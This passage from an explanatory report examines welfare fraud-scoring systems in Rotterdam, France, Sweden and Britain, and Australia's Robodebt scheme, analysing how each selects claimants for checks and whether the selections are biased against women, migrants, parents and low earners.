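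The city ranked all recipients by their scores, and people in the top tenth were likely to face an investigation. It usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of them a year and could skip anyone it had checked recently. An official then interviewed the person and decided whether the benefit was correct. Some people only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while investigators went into other people's homes and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to lower benefits, large repayments or loss of the benefit.

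### Caseworkers' notes

The 315 inputs included age, sex, neighborhood, past relationships and hobbies. About 20 concerned language. Another 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED. A caseworker could record that someone's clothes, makeup or hair were unsuitable for a job application, or judge how well the person persuaded others.

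The city discarded what such notes said about a claimant's attitude before calculating the fraud score. It converted the field for general comments to 1 if a caseworker had written anything and 0 if it was blank. A note that a claimant "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that he did show such desire. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the model would use their comments, or that it would treat praise and criticism alike.

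Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and for one migrant profile the missing comments raised the score slightly. Caseworkers may have taken less interest in these people, or may have had less to write after a conversation in a language the claimant barely spoke. Either way, the score could reflect differences in how caseworkers kept their files rather than the claimant's attitude.

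Some assessments did keep their meaning. For example, caseworkers estimated how long each person would need to find a job, and often gave pessimistic estimates for people who had not met the Dutch language requirement.

### Comparing groups and changing traits

Lighthouse Reports first scored the real records and compared how many people in each group landed in the top tenth. For sex, equal treatment in this sense means:

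P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

Here P(high risk | woman) is the share of women with a high-risk score. A gap between real women and men does not show that sex caused it, since the women might also be younger. Lighthouse Reports therefore ran a counterfactual test as well. It made two copies of every record, changed everyone to a woman in one copy and a man in the other, and scored both. Equal treatment now means:

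P(high risk | woman, other traits) = P(high risk | man, same other traits)

The table compares the main results with the cues that influence the public.

| Trait | Effect on risk | Usual effect on public sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch rather than good Dutch | 2.22 times as likely to be high risk | Foreign origin lowers it |
| Youth | Scores rise steadily the younger a person is | Lowers it |
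| Being a woman rather than a man | 1.25 times as likely | No consistent effect |
| Having children rather than none | A little over twice as likely | Raises it weakly |
| Money trouble rather than none | More than twice as likely | Need raises it |

The language result comes from changing all the variables for Dutch proficiency at once. The most influential was whether a person had met the language requirement, under which recipients must learn Dutch or risk losing some or all of their benefit. People who had not met it were almost twice as likely to be rated high risk as those who had. When Lighthouse Reports changed only this variable, the ratio was still more than 1.5, so other traits explain only part of the gap.

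The model did not use race, ethnicity or birthplace, but language can act as a proxy for them. The scores only partly matched a general public suspicion of migrants, since Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were underrepresented among the high scores. The variable for spoken language was also unreliable. Half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city did not know what it meant.

Age was the most important variable, nearly three times as important as the next by the city's own measure. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. Changing only sex had a much smaller effect, with women scoring almost 0.02 higher on average, about twice the gap between the real women and men. Some other trait, perhaps better Dutch, must have partly offset the effect of being a woman.

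The counterfactual test showed a much smaller difference for parents than the comparison of real groups did. When every record was changed to show one child, the share rated high-risk was 1.09 times what it would be if parenthood made no difference. Most of the gap between real parents and other people therefore came from things that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

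### The struggling mother and the migrant worker

The journalists also changed several traits together, starting with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and gradually turning him into "Sara", a single mother. In their ranking of 30,000 people, a higher number meant a higher risk, and anyone ranked above 27,000 was likely to face an investigation.

| Change to the record | Places moved | New position |
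|---|---|---|
| None | | 16,815 |
| Woman instead of man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara's money trouble moved her past the cutoff. The ranking positions are approximate because the city shared only the average and spread of the real scores, and Lighthouse Reports had to simulate the rest of the ranking. How many places she moves with each change also depends on the order of the changes.

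The same man ended up at about 28,750 when the journalists turned him into "Yusef", an Arabic-speaking migrant. Speaking Arabic and not Dutch moved him 3,396 places, and a caseworker's doubts about his chances of finding work moved him another 3,290. Living with roommates in a mostly migrant neighborhood moved him the most, 5,245 places. Having roommates has some legal relevance, since people generally receive less under Dutch welfare law if they share a home with other adults, but using the neighborhood is harder to justify on those grounds.

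The model rated a migrant mother's combination of traits the riskiest. She was more than five times as likely to be scored high risk as a single Dutch man with the opposite traits. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone in the data her traits, the model scored more than 26 percent of them as high risk. Some of the resulting profiles were implausible, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, so the figure better reflects how the model combined traits than how many real mothers it selected.

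### What the labels recorded

About half the people in the training data were labeled as having broken a rule. When the city investigated people chosen at random, it found irregularities in only about 21 percent of cases. The rate was higher in the training data because it also included people the city had investigated for other reasons, such as anonymous tips or themed checks on groups like all the men in one postal code. The city also used the model's scores to choose people to investigate, and it used the results to build a new version each year.

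If the rate of irregular cases in the files had been about 2.4 times too high for every group, the model would have scored everyone too high but could still have ranked them in the same order. The order would be wrong if the city had found its cases differently in different groups, which is the selective labels problem again. The city declined to explain how it had selected the people in the data.

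The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. A decision tree trained on so few young people tends to score them based on the records of somewhat older people, so most of the scores the city gave people under 27 were in effect guesses. This does not discredit the whole age pattern, because scores also fell between later age groups, for which there were more examples.

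The label also covered both forgetting a form and hiding income. Rotterdam itself said that many violations occurred because recipients had to report small changes in income or living situation immediately, through a process many of them did not understand. A person with poor Dutch could therefore get a higher fraud score because others with poor Dutch had struggled with the form.

### How well it predicted

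The city tried out an early version in 2017 before using the model more widely. According to the project team's report, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), officials ended a benefit or demanded money back in about 40 percent of high-scoring cases and 30 percent of a randomly selected control group. They ended the benefits of 22 percent of the 151 high scorers they investigated, compared with 9 percent of the control group. The team concluded that the model worked and estimated that 3,000 checks a year could save about €2 million.

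A later internal evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks find irregularities in 21 of every 100 people, checks based on the model would find them in about 32, and the other 68 would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's evaluation for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the 50 percent figure is right, but an improvement of this size is a weak reason to put so many people who followed the rules through an intrusive check.

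### Hardship as a warning sign

The model's high scores for young people and people with poor Dutch broadly match the public's views, but its high scores for parents and people with money trouble do not. The public usually treats need as a reason to help, whereas having children or unpaid bills made a claimant in Rotterdam more likely to be investigated. The childcare benefits model also selected many poor and single parents, but with Rotterdam's model, Lighthouse Reports could change these traits directly and see the score rise.

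One explanation is that people in the vignette experiments decided how much help a claimant should get, while the model estimated whether an investigator would find something wrong. A mother with two children, a former partner and debts probably has more changes to report than a man who lives alone, and so more chances to make a mistake. Someone who cannot pay the rent may also be more tempted to hide a cash job. Need could therefore raise a claimant's risk score even if everyone who helped build the model sympathized with poor mothers. Speaking poor Dutch may raise scores for the same reason, so the cues that do match public opinion are weaker evidence of prejudice than they appear.

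The model could still encode lay judgments, because the public does not always sympathize with need. People may see debt as a sign of irresponsibility, which would make it a control cue. The model recorded how many days a person had had financial problems, but that number does not show whether the person was to blame. Many people also hold a stereotype of the single mother who has children to live on benefits. The theory is therefore plausible, but if a low score for mothers would count as public sympathy and a high score as a public stereotype, no result could count against it. Supporting it requires separate evidence about where the suspicion came from.

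### An older idea of the good claimant

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025), Gerwin van Schie, Laura Candidatu and Diletta Huyskes draw on Dutch history to argue that the model continued a long practice of policing claimants by race, gender and family life. They attribute this to widely shared beliefs about deserving and undeserving citizens rather than to the prejudices of individual programmers or officials.

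Their argument begins with welfare cuts from the 1970s onward. Dutch governments increasingly tied benefits to a person's efforts to find work, and politicians often portrayed those who could not comply as exploiting the system. Debates about the supposed failure of multiculturalism then added a cultural ideal of the citizen as hard-working, emancipated and white, with the migrant as the opposite.

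Ideas about family also played a part. Van Schie and his coauthors draw on the historian Chelsea Schields, who traced publicly funded research from the 1970s on Surinamese and Antillean families. The research linked Black family life and single motherhood with reliance on welfare. Schields argues that it encouraged institutions to look for the causes of poverty in families' behavior when they should have looked at wider inequality. Van Schie and his coauthors compare this with the American stereotype of the "welfare queen", a poor, nonwhite mother who cheats the system.

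They then compare this history with the city's list of variables, ranked by importance on a scale where age scores 100. The time since the city had imposed a language requirement scores 15.2, the length of the current relationship 12.4, a mother's age at the birth of her first child 11.2, the number of children 10.9 and being a woman 9.9. They conclude from these variables that the city saw the greatest risk in migrant women who had become mothers young and had many children.

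The list cannot support this conclusion by itself, because importance measures how much the model used a variable, not whether the variable raised or lowered the score. The list would look the same if large families had received lower scores. Lighthouse Reports tested all 315 variables, and its results show the direction of the effect for traits such as sex, parenthood and Dutch proficiency. Van Schie and his coauthors also chose 14 of the 315 variables, and a reader looking for a different history might have chosen others.

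Some of the family variables have an ordinary legal explanation. A couple's income and living arrangements affect how much welfare they can receive, so an official with no views about single mothers would still want to know about a partner. A mother's age at first birth is harder to explain this way, because it has no obvious bearing on whether her current benefit is correct. The city's system had to calculate it by subtracting her oldest child's age from her own. The city kept this variable when it removed sex and several language variables in 2021.

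That variable is some of the better evidence for the historical argument, though the developers may have created it simply because the data allowed it. Van Schie and his coauthors write that the model had no data on how much welfare people received. But the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, lists the benefit amount among the model's inputs. If the city is right, the model relied less exclusively on people's identities than the historical argument suggests.

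It is easier to support the more modest claim that older ideas about claimants could shape which patterns the model could find, even if its developers did not share those ideas. Welfare offices had long collected information about relationships, children and integration because officials and legislators thought it mattered, and a model can only find patterns in the information an agency has kept.

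### The missing error rates

None of this shows whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. Lighthouse Reports asked for data on how often investigators found violations in each group, but the city refused on legal grounds that it did not specify. The journalists also lacked the fraud labels for the people in the training data.

*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) used 94,274 national Dutch records that distinguished people of Western and non-Western background. The sample cannot show how common welfare fraud was in either group, because the researchers balanced the numbers of people with and without a conviction for it. Convictions also depend on whom a municipality had investigated.

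The city could partly answer the question using the random checks behind its 21 percent figure, if it had enough of them to compare groups. If mothers with money trouble had the same rate of irregularities as single men, the model's higher scores for those mothers would be wrong, and older suspicions about them would be a more likely source. If the mothers had a higher rate, the scores could be accurate, but the city would still have to decide whether confusion over a form justifies sending an investigator.

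### The city's reply

Rotterdam accepted the main findings. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, said the city had released the model because it wanted to be open and learn from others. The city's own tests had also found that some groups were overrepresented among the high scores. It changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model. It came to see the language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading and writing.

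This was a considerable change from 2021, when the city councillor Richard Moti said there was "no bias in both the input and output". That same year the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology") that low literacy could act as a proxy and that the city had done too little to prevent biased results. The code contained a test for bias by age, sex, neighborhood and relationship status. De Rotte said the city never ran this test but had run similar ones.

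The city defended the purpose of the checks. Recipients must report changes in their lives, and the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more they may have to repay. It also objected to the word "fraud". In an answer that the Tweede Kamer published in 2021, the government relayed the city's position that the model estimated a risk rather than detecting fraud. Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) told its council that a re-examination was a periodic conversation, not a fraud investigation.

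That distinction is legally correct, since an official has to establish any violation separately. But the city had named the project "benefit fraud analytics", and one of its stated aims was to catch more fraudsters. The distinction also meant little to some of the people investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes Imane, a mother of three who was still in pain from abdominal surgery when two investigators questioned her in October 2021. She risked losing the money she used to pay her rent.

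The city also states in the Algorithm Register that the model did not process a person's age or health. This cannot be true of the version Lighthouse Reports tested, in which age was the most important variable and another variable counted the days a person had been medically exempt from applying for jobs.

Rotterdam tried to build a replacement but gave up because it could not rule out discrimination through variables such as language skills. An independent committee of officials, ombudsman staff and academics thought a simpler model could be acceptable under strict conditions. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) would allow the city to use age, living arrangements and missed appointments, but not the number of children, low literacy, professional appearance or caseworkers' free-text notes. It would also keep random checks permanently,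 so that the city could see whether the model was singling out the wrong people.

The committee's objection to using low literacy as a factor depends on what happens to the people selected. It accepts that people who struggle to read may make more mistakes, and would give the city more freedom to use this information to offer them help with their paperwork. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further, recommending that states ban all risk profiling in social security. Under such a ban, Rotterdam could still check people at random, as it did while using the model, and about four in five of those checks would find nothing wrong.

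## Fraud scores in France, Sweden and Britain

Rotterdam never released the figures that would show whether the people its model flagged broke the rules more often than others. The French and Swedish agencies have such figures because they also check some claimants at random. The British government compares its model with a random control group but has published few of the results. The French, Swedish and British systems offer a better test than Rotterdam's of whether flagged groups make more errors or officials merely distrust them.

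### The French score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees family benefits, housing aid and the minimum income for 13.8 million French households. It has scored claimants since 2010 to find people it may have overpaid, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net gained access to the code of earlier versions of the scoring system. Its *CAF* reports that poverty, unemployment, living on minimum benefits and living in a disadvantaged neighborhood all raised the score.

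CNAF introduced a new version in January 2026 and published its code. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) gives the weight of each variable. The model estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF built it from checks of 12,000 randomly chosen households, 18 percent of which had such an overpayment. The random selection avoids the selective labels problem. CNAF also keeps the weights fixed for several years, so the model does not learn from the checks it triggers.

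The model is a logistic regression. It starts from the same baseline for everyone and multiplies the odds of an overpayment by one weight for each fact about the household:

odds = baseline × weight 1 × weight 2 × …

chance = odds / (1 + odds)

A weight above 1 raises the score, and a weight below 1 lowers it. The table shows the main weights in the formula that CNAF will use for everyone from March 2027. Until then, the score also includes an older formula for the months before claimants began receiving forms with their income already filled in. The last column shows how many households of each kind had a large overpayment in the random checks.

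| Fact about the household | Weight | Had a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly lowered the income already on the form, with no official check | 2.9 | 48% |
| Receives over €1,400 a month in benefits | 2.9 | 33% |
| Receives over €250 a month in in-work benefit | 2.6 | 42% |
| Has a child over 19 at home | 2.1 | 32% |
| Has income from self-employment | 1.8 | 44% |
| Moved on or off the minimum income at least twice in two years | 1.8 | 37% |
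| Includes a partner without work | 1.3 | 29% |
| Earns at least twice the minimum wage | 0.4 | 4% |
| Has a guardianship body managing its claim | 0.3 | 6% |

In one example, two single mothers each receive €900 a month in benefits. One has no job and no other income. The other earns four-fifths of the minimum wage, and her €900 includes more than €250 of in-work benefit. She has moved on or off the minimum income twice in two years as her hours changed. For comparison, a couple with two good salaries receives €150 a month in benefits.

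| Weight for | Mother without a job | Mother with a part-time job | Couple with two salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' employment | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Income | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total benefits | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| In-work benefit | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Moves on or off the minimum income | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| All weights multiplied | 1.8 | 8.4 | 0.32 |

The working mother's odds of a large overpayment are about 26 times the couple's and almost five times those of the mother without a job. If the couple had a 2 percent chance, the mother without a job would have about a 10 percent chance and the working mother about a 35 percent chance.

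Respondents in the vignette experiments would probably have favored the working mother, since they gave more to people who made an effort, but she gets the highest French risk score of the three. Among real claimants, CNAF reports that households with no income also get high scores less often than households with low earnings, which often change from month to month and are easier to report wrongly.

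Poor households also score high because CNAF chose to predict overpayments by their size in euros. A household receiving €50 a month in benefits would have to be ineligible for the whole amount for a year before its overpayment reached €600. A household receiving €1,400 a month could reach that sum if a much smaller share was paid in error. CNAF acknowledges that larger benefits raise the risk "mechanically". It might select different people if it predicted the share of a benefit paid in error.

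### CNAF's defence and the court case

CNAF says it is looking for overpayments, not fraud, which requires intent. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks, and only 7 percent of them ended in a finding of fraud. Those 166,000 were less than 1 percent of all checks, most of which were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. But the score led to 46 percent of the checks that inspectors carried out in person, which are the most intrusive kind.

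Checks can also help claimants. A quarter of the money that CNAF's checks corrected in 2024 was owed to households. The model doesn't target these underpayments. CNAF's reason is that about 60 percent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. This is a reasonable argument for putting more effort into overpayments, but it means that CNAF doesn't search equally for both kinds of mistake.

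When CNAF built the new version, it tried to keep a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. It left out sex and address because no benefit rule depended on them. It kept the age of children because some payments stop at a certain age, and because older children may have earnings that parents forget to report. It excluded nationality, even though foreigners face special conditions that can lead to overpayments. Under this test, Rotterdam could hardly have kept a mother's age at the birth of her first child as a variable.

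There is some evidence of past distrust at CNAF. A question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cites a France Info report that a 2012 internal CNAF circular recommended targeting people born outside the European Union. If the report is accurate, officials wrote down a preference that matches the public's identity criterion. They may have had the special conditions for foreigners in mind, but those conditions concern legal status, and many people born abroad are French citizens. The circular is weak evidence about the 2026 model, which has no data on birthplace or nationality.

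In October 2024, 15 organizations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, arguing that it violates privacy and the right to equal treatment. A larger coalition filed a new brief in December 2025. It included a 2025 internal study in which, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), CNAF acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. In a January 2026 statement published by the trade union federation Solidaires, the coalition asked the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so that a ruling would apply across Europe. The Conseil d'État had not yet ruled.

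French law allows people to be treated differently if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. CNAF believes its new model passes this test because the agency has too few staff to check everyone. It accepts that the model singles out people with low incomes, but considers this inevitable when so many benefits depend on income.

### Swedish parents with sick children

Swedish parents who miss work to care for a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to choose some of them for checks, and sent those with the highest scores to investigators of suspected deliberate fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes three years of refused requests for information about the model. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet eventually obtained data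 from the agency's supervisory body, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment.

The data covered 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017, of whom 1,047 were picked at random and 5,082 by the model. Investigators recorded whether each person's application contained a mistake. Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate how common mistakes were among all 977,730 applicants, and compared this with the people the model selected.

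| Groups compared | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of wrongful selection among people without mistakes | Ratio of how often selections proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

Here, people have a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad. The model selected only about one applicant in 190, so an honest parent in any of these groups was unlikely to face a check because of it, though the risk was unequal across the groups.

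The random sample showed that women did not make more mistakes than men. An earlier randomized experiment, *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), found that excess use made up 28 percent of men's total use of the benefit and 19 percent of women's. The experiment took place in 2006, so it is weaker evidence about parents in 2017. Still, neither source suggests that mothers in general deserved more suspicion.

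Checking one group more often than another does not by itself prove that a score is biased, even if both groups make mistakes at the same rate. Suppose an agency has 1,000 mothers and 1,000 fathers, with 150 mistakes in each group. Every father has a 15 percent chance of making one. Among the mothers, 100 work irregular shifts and have a 60 percent chance, while the other 900 have a 10 percent chance. If the agency checks the 100 riskiest people, it will check only mothers, although its scores are accurate and mothers make no more mistakes overall than fathers.

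Something similar could have happened in Sweden, but the last column of the table is some evidence against it. If the model had selected more women because their mistakes were easier to predict, its selections of women should have been correct about as often as its selections of men, but they were correct slightly less often. Although the difference is small, together with the random sample it makes women the strongest Swedish example of a group the model treated as riskier than the evidence justified.

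The result for people of foreign background is harder to interpret. The model selected them far more often, but checks on those selected were also more likely to find a mistake, which suggests that at least part of the gap reflected real differences. Inspectors compared applications with records from employers and preschools, which left less room for personal judgment than a welfare interview would. However, people of foreign background, people without a degree and people with low incomes each made up a larger share of those selected than of those with mistakes in the random sample. Lighthouse Reports could not tell how much these groups overlapped, because it received the data for each characteristic separately. It also had no access to the model's variables.

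### Did the Swedish model find more mistakes?

The agency defends its models as more accurate than random selection. Its analysts Arnek and Lovén (2018) reported in *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* that 64 percent of the people the risk profile selected in 2017 had a mistake. In the random checks, inspectors found mistakes in 359 of 1,065 applications, or 34 percent.

The first figure counts people and the second counts applications, so they are not directly comparable. Inspectors checked about 2.6 applications for each person the model selected. If each application had an independent 34 percent chance of containing a mistake, about two-thirds of these people would have had at least one mistake by chance alone. The same parents probably repeat their mistakes, so the figure would be lower, but the comparison still exaggerates the model's advantage.

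Arnek and Lovén also report figures that allow a fairer comparison. Inspectors found about 1.5 wrongly claimed days per application in the model's selections and 0.5 in the random sample. Longer applications could explain some of the difference, but the model was probably better than chance at finding money paid in error.

Arnek and Lovén also could not tell from the checks how many mistakes were intentional, so the errors found can't all be counted as fraud. Caseworkers told them that parents often misunderstood the rules or filled in the form incorrectly. In a closer review of 1,013 randomly selected applications, 269 would have led to a wrong payment, and in 40 of those the mistake amounted to only minutes.

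The agency nevertheless publishes estimates of intentional fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency takes a random sample and counts every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without asking whether the parent meant to cheat. This rule classified almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud. With a limit of four days, the share would have been just over 6 percent. The agency refused to explain why it chose two. This is better evidence of distrust than the selection rates, because officials inferred a parent's intentions from the number of days alone.

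The agency did not dispute Lighthouse Reports' findings or methods. It replied that being wrongly selected was not a disadvantage, since a human investigator makes the final decision. Yet it had created its own equal treatment test, which would make little sense if selection did no harm. The test was also lenient, since Lighthouse Reports calculated that the model could pass even if it selected nearly four times as many women as men.

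Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the agency stopped using the model that summer, and that IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. The agency also said it had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now report absences directly. An official can use such a report to check whether a particular parent was at work, without considering what similar parents have done.

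### Advances on Universal Credit

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can request an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. Staff review the highest-scoring requests and decide whether to pay. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on past claimants' data and fraud referrals, so the model could have learned any bias in those referrals.

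DWP's February 2024 analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department still saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The legal charity Public Law Project had obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, DWP promised to publish its bias analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

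The first published assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to staff with how often staff then refused to pay because they thought the request was fraudulent.

- The model referred claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and staff upheld more of those referrals.
- It also referred some older groups more often, but staff upheld fewer of those referrals.
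- It referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff upheld the referrals at the same rate for both.

DWP considers it a good sign when both rates move in the same direction, as they did for younger claimants, because it takes this to mean that the model refers a group in line with how common fraud is among that group's requests. But the second rate covers only the requests that the model referred, so it does not measure fraud in the group as a whole. An accurate model might well refer one group more often than another, with referrals that are correct equally often for both. The results for non-UK nationals fit this pattern, but DWP counts them as an inconsistency. The results for older claimants are more worrying, since the model referred them more often and those referrals were correct less often.

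Random checks could show whether fraud is more common in the groups that DWP's model refers most often. DWP says the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group, but it gives only this overall comparison, not the control group's results by age and nationality.

DWP decided to keep using the model and to retrain it. It gave several reasons.

- Staff make every decision. They don't see the score or know that the model made the referral, and some of the cases they review come from the control group.
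- Genuine claimants whose requests the model flags wait a median of one day longer for their money.
- The alternatives would be to let fraud through or to ask everyone for evidence, which would delay more people.

Hiding the score is a safeguard because staff cannot treat it as a reason to refuse, although they can still judge a claimant by other facts in the file. The short median delay is also reassuring, but it covers only requests that staff approved, so it excludes genuine claimants whom they wrongly refused.

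DWP could not test for bias by race or sex because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The model apparently does not use nationality. IMA (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, says DWP assured it of this with classified information. If so, the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals must come from other facts in their claims. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that DWP also found disparities in several models it was piloting.

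In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. In a written answer for the government on October 22, Lilian Greenwood gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be literally true of the advances model, which sends requests to staff who decide on payment. But DWP calls the model a fraud prevention control and measures its success by how many fraudulent requests it finds.

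Greenwood also mentioned Targeted Case Reviews, in which officials check Universal Credit claims that may be wrong. A live test of a model for choosing these cases became public in November 2026. Such a model could determine whose claims officials examine, even if it sent no one directly to a fraud investigator.

### When honest mistakes raise a score

An accurate score can still be unfair, because the government's rules make mistakes more likely for some people. French workers on low pay must report their income every three months to receive in-work benefit. CNAF says they have to report many kinds of income and often misunderstand which ones count. Family allowances depend mostly on income data that CNAF collects automatically, and receiving them slightly lowers the score in CNAF's older formula. A worker on low pay can therefore get a higher score than a better-paid parent even if both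 are equally honest and careful.

Two of CNAF's variables support this explanation. Households whose claims a guardianship body manages have far lower odds of a large overpayment, which CNAF attributes to help with the paperwork. These households may also have steadier incomes, though the model adjusts for some of that. The other variable, in the older formula, concerns child maintenance. Compared with households that did not have to answer the question, the weight is 1.9 both for people who report receiving maintenance and for people who report receiving none. The variable therefore seems to identify people who fill in the quarterly form rather than single out separated parents.

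Accurate scores reduce the total number of needless checks. In CNAF's random sample, 42 percent of households receiving the most in-work benefit had a large overpayment. CNAF could expect to find 42 such cases by checking 100 of these households, but would have to check about 233 households chosen at random to find as many. On this argument, random checks would intrude on more people who had done nothing wrong. Finding the overpayments would also keep some households from building up a larger debt.

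CNAF would check the other 58 households, which have no large overpayment, because households like them often have one. Someone who cares mainly about the total number of intrusions would accept this, but someone who thinks people should answer only for their own conduct would not. More accurate prediction would reduce the number of needless checks but would not settle that disagreement.

Governments can also prevent some mistakes. Since March 2025, France has filled in most of the income on the quarterly forms using data from employers and social insurance bodies. CNAF expects this to greatly reduce errors in in-work benefit and the minimum income, and to make many existing checks unnecessary. It plans to use some of the staff time this saves for more checks based on the risk score.

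## Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income that benefit recipients had declared years earlier with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. It wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. France now uses employers' data to fill in claimants' income for them, so that fewer people make mistakes when declaring it.

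The scheme is a difficult case for the view that automated welfare systems encode folk judgments. Unlike Rotterdam's model, Robodebt's formula used no trait of the claimant except income, so it could not penalize someone for being foreign or for having quit a job. Any judgment about who deserves help must lie outside the formula, in the decision to apply it to benefit recipients or in what the government made them prove.

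Much of the evidence comes from the former judge Catherine Holmes's royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her preface and overview.

### How averaging created a debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. The tax office had no fortnightly figures, only the total each employer paid and the period of the job. Employers could give the whole financial year as the period. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period.

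Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year. She receives benefits and truthfully declares no income. She then finds a job, stops receiving benefits and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $1,000 a fortnight

She now seems to have earned $13,000 while on benefits without declaring any of it. If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put all the money in the correct half of the year.

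The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules, which varied, so this example uses an invented rule. The first $150 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425

debt = 13 × $425 = $5,525

The table compares her with a man who worked all year for $1,000 a fortnight, claimed benefits for the first 13 fortnights and hid his wages.

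| | Honest woman | Man who hid his wages |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Declared income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $0 |
| Real income per fortnight after leaving benefits | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Debt under Robodebt | $5,525 | $5,525 |
| Real overpayment | $0 | $5,525 |

If her year on benefits was 2011–12, her letter might have come in late 2016. DHS would have sent it to the postal address or online account it had on file, but she might have moved or stopped checking the account. If she did not reply, DHS would have recorded the debt and could have added a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to $6,077.50. It could then have sent debt collectors or taken her tax refund. If it had taken a $2,000 refund before the scheme collapsed, the government would have returned that money in 2020 and canceled the remaining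 $4,077.50.

Replying did not always help. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. Some confirmed the amount because the yearly total was right, and nobody had warned them that DHS would then average it.

### How few people had steady earnings

Peter Whiteford, a social security expert at the Australian National University, analyzed recipients' earnings for the Royal Commission and summarized his findings on the website Austaxpolicy. The data covered 2010–11 to 2018–19 and the five payments that accounted for about 91 percent of the people reviewed from 2016 onward.

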